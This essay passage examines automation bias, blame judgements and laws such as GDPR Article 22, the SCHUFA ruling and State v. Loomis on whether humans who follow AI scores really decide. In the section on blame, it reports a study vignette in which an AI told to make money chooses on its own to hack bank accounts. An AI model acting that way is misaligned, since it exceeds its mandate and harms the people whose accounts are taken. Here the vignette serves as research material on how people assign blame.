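If seeing the output too early is the problem, an obvious remedy is to make people answer first, but the evidence for this is mixed. Steyvers and Kumar cite a 2019 study in which people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice became more accurate than people without help, perhaps because they had to think about the problem independently. Later studies found no overall difference in performance. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. This shows that the chatbot was useful, but not that answering first protected the students from its mistakes.

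Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has another advantage, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. It gives a bank or hospital the initial judgments it needs to count how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

Time seems to help more reliably. Steyvers and Kumar report a 2022 study in which people were more likely to notice the AI's errors when they had longer to consider its prediction. Delaying the advice can also improve accuracy, possibly because people use the wait to think. Wilson and colleagues gave participants in the hiring experiment only about a minute for each qualified candidate, because real recruiters work under similar pressure. An officer with ninety seconds for each loan has similarly little time.

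Experience helped the radiologists, but even very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. This second effect limits how much experience can help, because even a veteran loan officer can't check a prediction about next year the way a radiologist can look at a mammogram again.

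Explaining an AI's prediction doesn't necessarily help people judge it. In a 2021 study that Steyvers and Kumar discuss, showing people which features had influenced the AI's prediction made them more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. This fits the finding about moral advice, where giving reasons made a questionable answer more persuasive. One suggestion is to highlight the relevant information but withhold the prediction, so that people have to draw their own conclusions.

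People can use advice selectively when they have good information about it. In a 2022 study, also described by Steyvers and Kumar, participants who made many decisions with an AI took account of its confidence, their own confidence and its overall performance. Their strategy was close to optimal. This is some of the strongest support for the standard model, because the participants judged when to rely on the AI instead of trusting or distrusting it in general.

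*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes an attempt to help doctors do the same. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

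The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models. So the doctors may have reconsidered the case, or they may just have followed a second AI output instead of the first. The improvement is valuable to patients either way, but only the first explanation would show that the doctors' own judgment made the difference. Planting errors in the traffic lights as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

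Wilson and colleagues also tried having some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening candidates. These participants were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons reached statistical significance.

### When disagreement needs defending

Participants in most of these experiments could reject the AI's advice without having to justify themselves to a manager, which people at work often can't do. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they used regularly. The doctors said they made the final decision and that checking and overriding the output was a normal part of their job. Workers in management described the opposite expectation. A recruiting director said that once the AI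 had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

This pressure can change what people do without changing what they think. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that he and his co-workers followed the AI's work schedule for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. They complied because they were checked on, not because they believed the schedule was right, so measuring only how often they followed it would overstate how much the AI persuaded them.

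The five finance workers had even less to decide. Their banks' software approved or refused loans, and the staff told customers the result. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They thought the software hadn't accounted for these circumstances. The managers were responding to the case, as the standard model expects, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result, so their response made little or no difference.

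Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that laboratory studies may underestimate how often people follow AI at work. Higher stakes could also have the opposite effect, by making people more careful. Steyvers and Kumar note that many studies use simulated AI, low-stakes problems and a single session, so they don't show how someone behaves after years of using the same system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) adds that most randomized studies of diagnostic support use written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

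### Why influence doesn't locate the decision

Suppose a doctor compares an AI's diagnosis with her patient's symptoms, finds that it fits better than her own, and adopts it. Her colleague adopts the same diagnosis without reading the patient's notes. Both followed the advice, but the first doctor decided for herself, much as she would after consulting a specialist. If the advice is good, following it may be the best decision available, so the AI's influence on a doctor's choice isn't enough to show whether she made the decision herself.

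Following bad advice can be reasonable too. The radiologists had just seen the system get ten mammograms right in a row, so they had reason to trust it the first time it was wrong. If a respected colleague had misled them, most people would say that they had decided badly, not that the colleague had decided for them. We therefore can't tell from an error rate alone whether people decided badly or didn't decide at all.

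Averages also hide differences between people. The very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Each of them may have resisted about half of the wrong suggestions, or some may have resisted nearly all and others almost none. The bank would want to know which is true of its officers, because in the second case some could be excellent at catching wrong suggestions and others useless.

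Most of these experiments keep the case the same and change the advice. Testing whether a score informs an officer's decision or replaces it requires keeping the score the same and changing the case. A bank could do this by mixing a few altered files in with the real ones. If the officers regularly refused applicants with high scores but forged payslips, their decisions would depend on more than the score, even if their override rate was low.

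A loan officer who caught every forgery would have shown that he reads the files. But he might still approve the honest applicants without wondering whether to lend to them, and on Mele's account he then wouldn't have decided to. Researchers couldn't detect this by measuring his override rate or weight of advice.

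## Does the last human act settle who decided and who answers?

No test of the loan officer's work can show for certain whether he decided to refuse the woman who scored 0.64, but he was the last person to act before the bank turned her down. On the standard model, this usually means he decided, because the last human act records the decision, and whoever decided has to answer for it. On the rival views, the officer's click could come last without being the decision, and he might be the wrong person to receive her complaint.

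Ordinary people and courts hold others responsible without first agreeing on what deciding is, and both have now had to do this in cases involving AI.

### Blame for the same choice

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied who acted last and who chose what to do. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In other versions, the user orders the hacking, or the AI gives instructions and a human does the hacking. Participants in the UK and the US rated how much blame the human and the AI each deserved, from 0 to 100.

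| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hacking, AI did it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI ordered the hacking, human did it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

The first row fits the instrument form of the standard model. The user decided on the crime and the AI carried it out, so participants mostly blamed the user, even though the AI acted last. In the second row, the user never chose the hacking, and participants mostly blamed the AI. They seem to have assigned blame according to who chose the means, which makes it harder to trace everything an AI agent does back to the person who gave it a goal.

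The second and fourth rows show that people also blame a human more than an AI for the same choice. A human who chose to hack got 94 points of blame, and an AI that chose to hack got 74. The gap was wider when they hacked on orders, with 87 points for the human and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. They compared groups recruited at different times, and the story involves an obvious crime, so the size of the gap may differ for a bank officer who refuses a loan.

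A further experiment casts doubt on how far these ratings can be relied on. The researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings, while the AI's stayed about the same. Nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of blame, and if Kiener is right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount, they were wrong to treat it as one. A bank could take advantage of this by mentioning a data supplier, a scoring model and a decision engine in its refusal letter. Readers might then blame the officer less for the same click.

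### Punishing people who followed advice

Other experiments come closer to the position of the loan officer, who followed advice rather than ordering a crime. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 940 people about a driver whose car warns him of danger, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, if an AI warning system was on than if it was off. They rated the AI 47 points more responsible when it was on, but still much less responsible than the driver. Most also described the AI as a tool.

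Longin and colleagues concluded that people share responsibility with an AI assistant but not with an ordinary device, because a second group who read about a warning system without AI showed no reliable effect. But the driver's rating fell by 17 points in that group too. The drop wasn't significant in their main statistical model, but the confidence interval they report for it excludes zero, so the contrast between AI and ordinary devices is less clear than they concluded. People may excuse a driver a little whenever a device was supposed to help him.

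Ratings cost nothing to give, so Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, made people pay to punish. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to offset carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 evaluators in the United States saw what each decision-maker chose and what the advice recommended. An evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

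Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on someone who had kept everything without receiving advice. They spent 4.34, about a fifth less, when the person had followed advice to keep everything, and 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to share. It made no difference whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35).

This supports the adviser form of the standard model. The evaluators treated bad advice as a mild excuse but still held the person who followed it responsible, and advice from a machine excused that person no more than advice from a human. On a separate question, they assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, with average scores of 38 and 36 on a scale where 50 meant an equal split. Leib and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

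Evaluators in the experiment couldn't punish the adviser, which made it natural to focus on the decision-maker. The participants also knew what their choices would do. Someone who kept 100 points knew that the charity would get none, while the loan officer doesn't know that the score penalizes a postcode. So we can't tell from this result how people would treat an officer who followed a recommendation without being able to see what was wrong with it.

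### Feeling responsible

The people who act last also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the supervisor had seven seconds to choose an action. There were six possible actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving some supervisors with all six and others with four, two or one. Supervisors could also reject all the options. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did.

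Supervisors with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. But those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, even though the AI had removed four of the six before they could choose. They also didn't make significantly better decisions than people with all six. Only the group with a single option did better, and its members had almost nothing to decide. Those who felt less responsible didn't hold the AI's developer more responsible, so from their point of view some of the responsibility had disappeared.

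The participants were amateurs flying an imaginary drone, but the result is relevant to the hiring manager whose software removes 950 applicants. She may feel fully responsible for the hiring because she chose five people out of the remaining 50. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this feeling by offering pseudo-choices. If an AI left one sensible option and one absurd one, the supervisor might feel that she had decided, and others might blame her as if she had. In the study, the option to reject everything was already close to a pseudo-choice because it couldn't save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

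People can also give up a decision on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments in which more than 5,600 people were offered a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers paid out for one participant in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, but if they delegated, they would never learn the outcome. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI system about which they learned almost nothing.

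The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. When they could delegate the choice to an AI, 17 per cent did so, compared with 6.75 per cent when they could delegate it to a person. In the second experiment, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. Some participants in the second experiment faced a hypothetical choice. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent, but lowered delegation to humans from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent.

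People who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger with an AI. People who could delegate to an AI rated their responsibility at 4.13 out of 5 if they decided for themselves and 3.13 if they delegated. With a human delegate, the ratings were 3.97 and 3.21. Hüholt can't tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

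She did find signs of convenient reasoning. People rated AI as modestly better at moral decisions, 2.81 rather than 2.63 on a five-point scale, when a real donation was at stake and they could hand the decision to an AI. When they could hand it to a person instead, the stakes made no difference to how they rated AI. This suggests that a loan officer who dreads refusing people has a motive to trust the score, because trusting it would let him feel that the refusal wasn't really his.

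In this experiment, the last human act was handing the choice over. Di Nucci would say that people who delegate stay responsible for what follows, while Danaher would say that delegating a choice is different from making it. The participants' feelings lay between these positions. They felt less responsible after delegating, but their average rating was still above the middle of the scale.

### What these judgements can show

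These experiments asked participants about blame, causation, punishment or responsibility, but never about who decided, and people can be to blame for things they never decided. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI decision support, separates accountability from attributability, as Kozlovski does, and ratings of blame measure only accountability. The officer might deserve blame for not opening the file even if the refusal doesn't reflect his values.

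Popular opinion also can't settle whether an AI is an appropriate target for blame. Participants gave one AI 74 out of 100 points of blame, while most philosophers who write about moral agency say that such a system can't deserve any. The ratings differed a lot depending on whether the AI had chosen the crime or obeyed an order. This suggests that participants weren't using "blame" loosely, as people do when they blame the weather for a late train, because they would then probably have rated both cases about the same.

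The judgements do count against some claims about ordinary practice. In the hacking story, many people traced responsibility only as far as the AI, so the standard model can't be defended by saying that people naturally trace it to the last human decision. When people had to pay for their judgements, they treated an AI adviser much like a human one, which counts equally against the claim that an AI adviser's influence obviously lifts responsibility from the person advised.

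Such judgements also matter in practice because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If jurors blame a user less because a lawyer has described the software as two components, that will affect who pays, even if philosophers reject the reasoning.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known legal rule about who or what makes a decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. According to the law firm TLT, an organization may still use such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorizes it.

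The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to write the standard model into law. If a human acts between the score and the refusal, a bank can say that the decision wasn't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, says this qualification had long worried people. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023.

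The case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a woman in Germany, whom the court calls OQ, applied for a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a score estimating how likely she was to repay, and the lender refused her. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency told her the score and explained in general terms how scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

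SCHUFA's defence relied on the adviser form of the standard model, in which the score is evidence and the lender decides. According to the National Law Review, the agency argued that any harm to OQ came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

The CJEU considered three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, and the score did, because software had produced it. Third, the decision had to affect OQ seriously, and here the court relied on how lenders used scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on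 it to make, carry out or end a contract.

The court also reasoned that the law would leave a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision might not have been able to explain the score, since lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it. OQ could have asked both for reasons and received none.

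According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring. The CJEU did not itself rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. In 2025, it clarified what people in such situations can demand, in a case about an Austrian customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. She had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result.

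### The loan officer under Article 22

The refused applicant's bank calculated its own score, so no outside agency knows a method that the lender doesn't. The court's reasoning may still apply. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what it meant for AI. According to DataGuidance, an information service on privacy law, he said that AI systems often do the same preparatory work as a credit agency, and that their suggestions could count as decisions in their own right if they play a significant role. If the bank's officers refuse almost everyone who scores below 0.70, the applicant's 0.64 seems to play much the same role as SCHUFA's score.

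Suppose the bank replies that a person clicked "refuse". European data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 says the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as solely automated.

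So the bank could lose if a court found that the officer's review was only a formality, which would make the refusal an automated decision. It could also lose if the court found that the score was already an automated decision, however carefully the officer then worked. In that second case, a single loan can involve two decisions, the score and the refusal, which conflicts with the standard model's claim that the matter is settled at one identifiable point.

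"In almost all cases" is a weak test of influence, though, because a high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show what lenders would have concluded without the score.

If one of the exceptions allows the bank to decide automatically, Article 22 still often gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention, state her case and contest the result. The human then comes after the decision, which reverses the standard model's order. A person who reviews a refusal on appeal may well decide something, but the bank has already refused the application by then.

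In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 that would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may use them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A lender could then rely on the contract exception without first showing that using loan officers was impractical. The proposal would still leave open what counts as a "solely" automated decision.

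### Rules that require the human part to be real

Other legislators have kept the idea that a human decides and tried to specify what that requires. They disagree about whether to describe the powers the person must have or how she must act.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

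A bank could satisfy much of this with an officer who has all these powers but never even considers overriding a score. Faas and colleagues cite an argument that oversight based on pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the Act. That seems right, but a regulator would have to look beyond the screen's design to find pseudo-choices. The rules aren't yet in force for credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Credit scoring is in the earlier group.

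The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the new provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provisions, which took effect in February 2026, also made automated decisions easier to use. Except where sensitive data such as health records are involved, an organization may now generally let software make serious decisions about people if it tells them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask.

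So if the officer refused the woman who scored 0.64 without thinking, his involvement wasn't meaningful, and she gains a right to have a human look at her case. If he did think about it, she has no such right, because a human has already looked. That is sensible as long as the bank describes its officer's work honestly. But the bank has a reason to call his involvement meaningful, because then it doesn't have to give her a human review.

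California's privacy regulations are the most specific about what the human must do. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids that description only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that review. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for important decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

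An officer who approves or refuses by the cut-off without opening the file fails the second requirement. So would an officer who had only the score to review, and Meyer objected to calling a person's contribution meaningful in that situation. But an officer who reads every file and still always follows the score would pass. The regulations can require a review, but it's hard to see how any regulation could require the officer to be in doubt.

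California's September 2026 ban on AI-only decisions goes further for firings. An employer that leaves a firing to AI can't avoid the ban by notifying the worker or offering her an appeal. How much the ban protects her depends on what a manager must do for the decision to no longer count as AI-only. If little is required, a manager who reads out a dismissal that software recommended could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a choice she barely considered.

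### The judge who said he would have done the same

American courts faced the issue earlier, in a criminal case. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

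Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, while the program estimated risk from data about groups. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It held that judges could consider such scores as long as they didn't use them to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, and didn't treat them as the deciding factor. Reports containing the scores also had to include written warnings about the scores' limits.

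The ruling depends on the standard model. COMPAS supplied information and the judge decided, so Loomis received a human judgment about his own case. The main evidence for this came from the judge, who had other reasons for the sentence, including Loomis's record and the shooting, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

He may have been right. But people who had followed ChatGPT's moral advice underestimated how much it had influenced them, and a judge can't repeat the sentencing without the score. The written warnings are optimistic in the same way, since they work only if someone who knows about a score's faults can discount it by the right amount, which even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan couldn't always do.

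The two courts therefore looked for different things. In Wisconsin it was enough that the judge had the authority to depart from the score, gave other reasons, and sincerely said that he had decided. The CJEU looked at how lenders generally behaved and gave little weight to each lender's freedom to lend. If a German bank's officers testified that they considered every applicant carefully, they would sound like the judge in *Loomis*, but their testimony might not satisfy the CJEU if they refused nearly everyone with a low score.

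The difference may partly reflect what each complainant wanted. Loomis wanted a new sentence, and his judge had at least explained the one he gave, whereas OQ wanted an explanation that only the agency that produced the score could supply.

### Whether courts find the decision or assign it

In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for the purpose of an import duty, which didn't change their botanical classification as fruit. One could similarly read the SCHUFA judgment as ruling only that certain scores count as decisions for the purposes of data protection, which would leave open where anyone decides.

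Some of the court's reasoning looks like an attempt to find out what happened. If lenders had ignored SCHUFA's scores, the court would have had no grounds for saying that the scores affected people seriously. Whether lenders rely on the scores is a factual question, close to the question of whether a score informs a judgment or replaces it. The Amsterdam court's question about what Uber's reviewers had done was also factual.

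By contrast, if OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for reasons, that gap in protection is a good reason to treat the score as a decision, but it isn't evidence that the score was one. The court didn't need to ask whether SCHUFA's software formed an intention, and on Mele's account the software didn't decide anything. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The CJEU counted the prediction as a decision because of what happened next, without having to deny that the two usually differ.

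The reliance test shows that the court wasn't describing one person's mind. Suppose the officer thinks for ten minutes about the woman who scored 0.64 and then refuses her. Her score probably counts as an automated decision if his colleagues refuse 99 per cent of applicants with similar scores, but probably doesn't if they refuse 60 per cent. His ten minutes of thought are the same in both cases, and what he decided couldn't depend on what his colleagues did with other people's files.

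The American and British rules also reflect their purposes. California's three requirements cover knowledge, information and authority, roughly what philosophers require before holding someone responsible. California doesn't require the person to have formed an intention or been uncertain. An outsider can check whether an officer opened a file and had the power to change the result, but not whether he was ever in doubt. A legislator who wanted enforceable rules would therefore have to leave out doubt even if Mele's account of deciding were correct.

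The courts have shown that a person can be owed reasons by someone other than the last human to act, though SCHUFA doesn't prove the first rival view right and *Loomis* doesn't prove the standard model right. OQ gained a possible claim against the agency that scored her, and the lender still had to answer for refusing her. The woman who scored 0.64 could make a similar claim without proving anything about the officer's state of mind. The officer sees only the number, so she needs someone else at the bank to find out that the system marked her down for her postcode.
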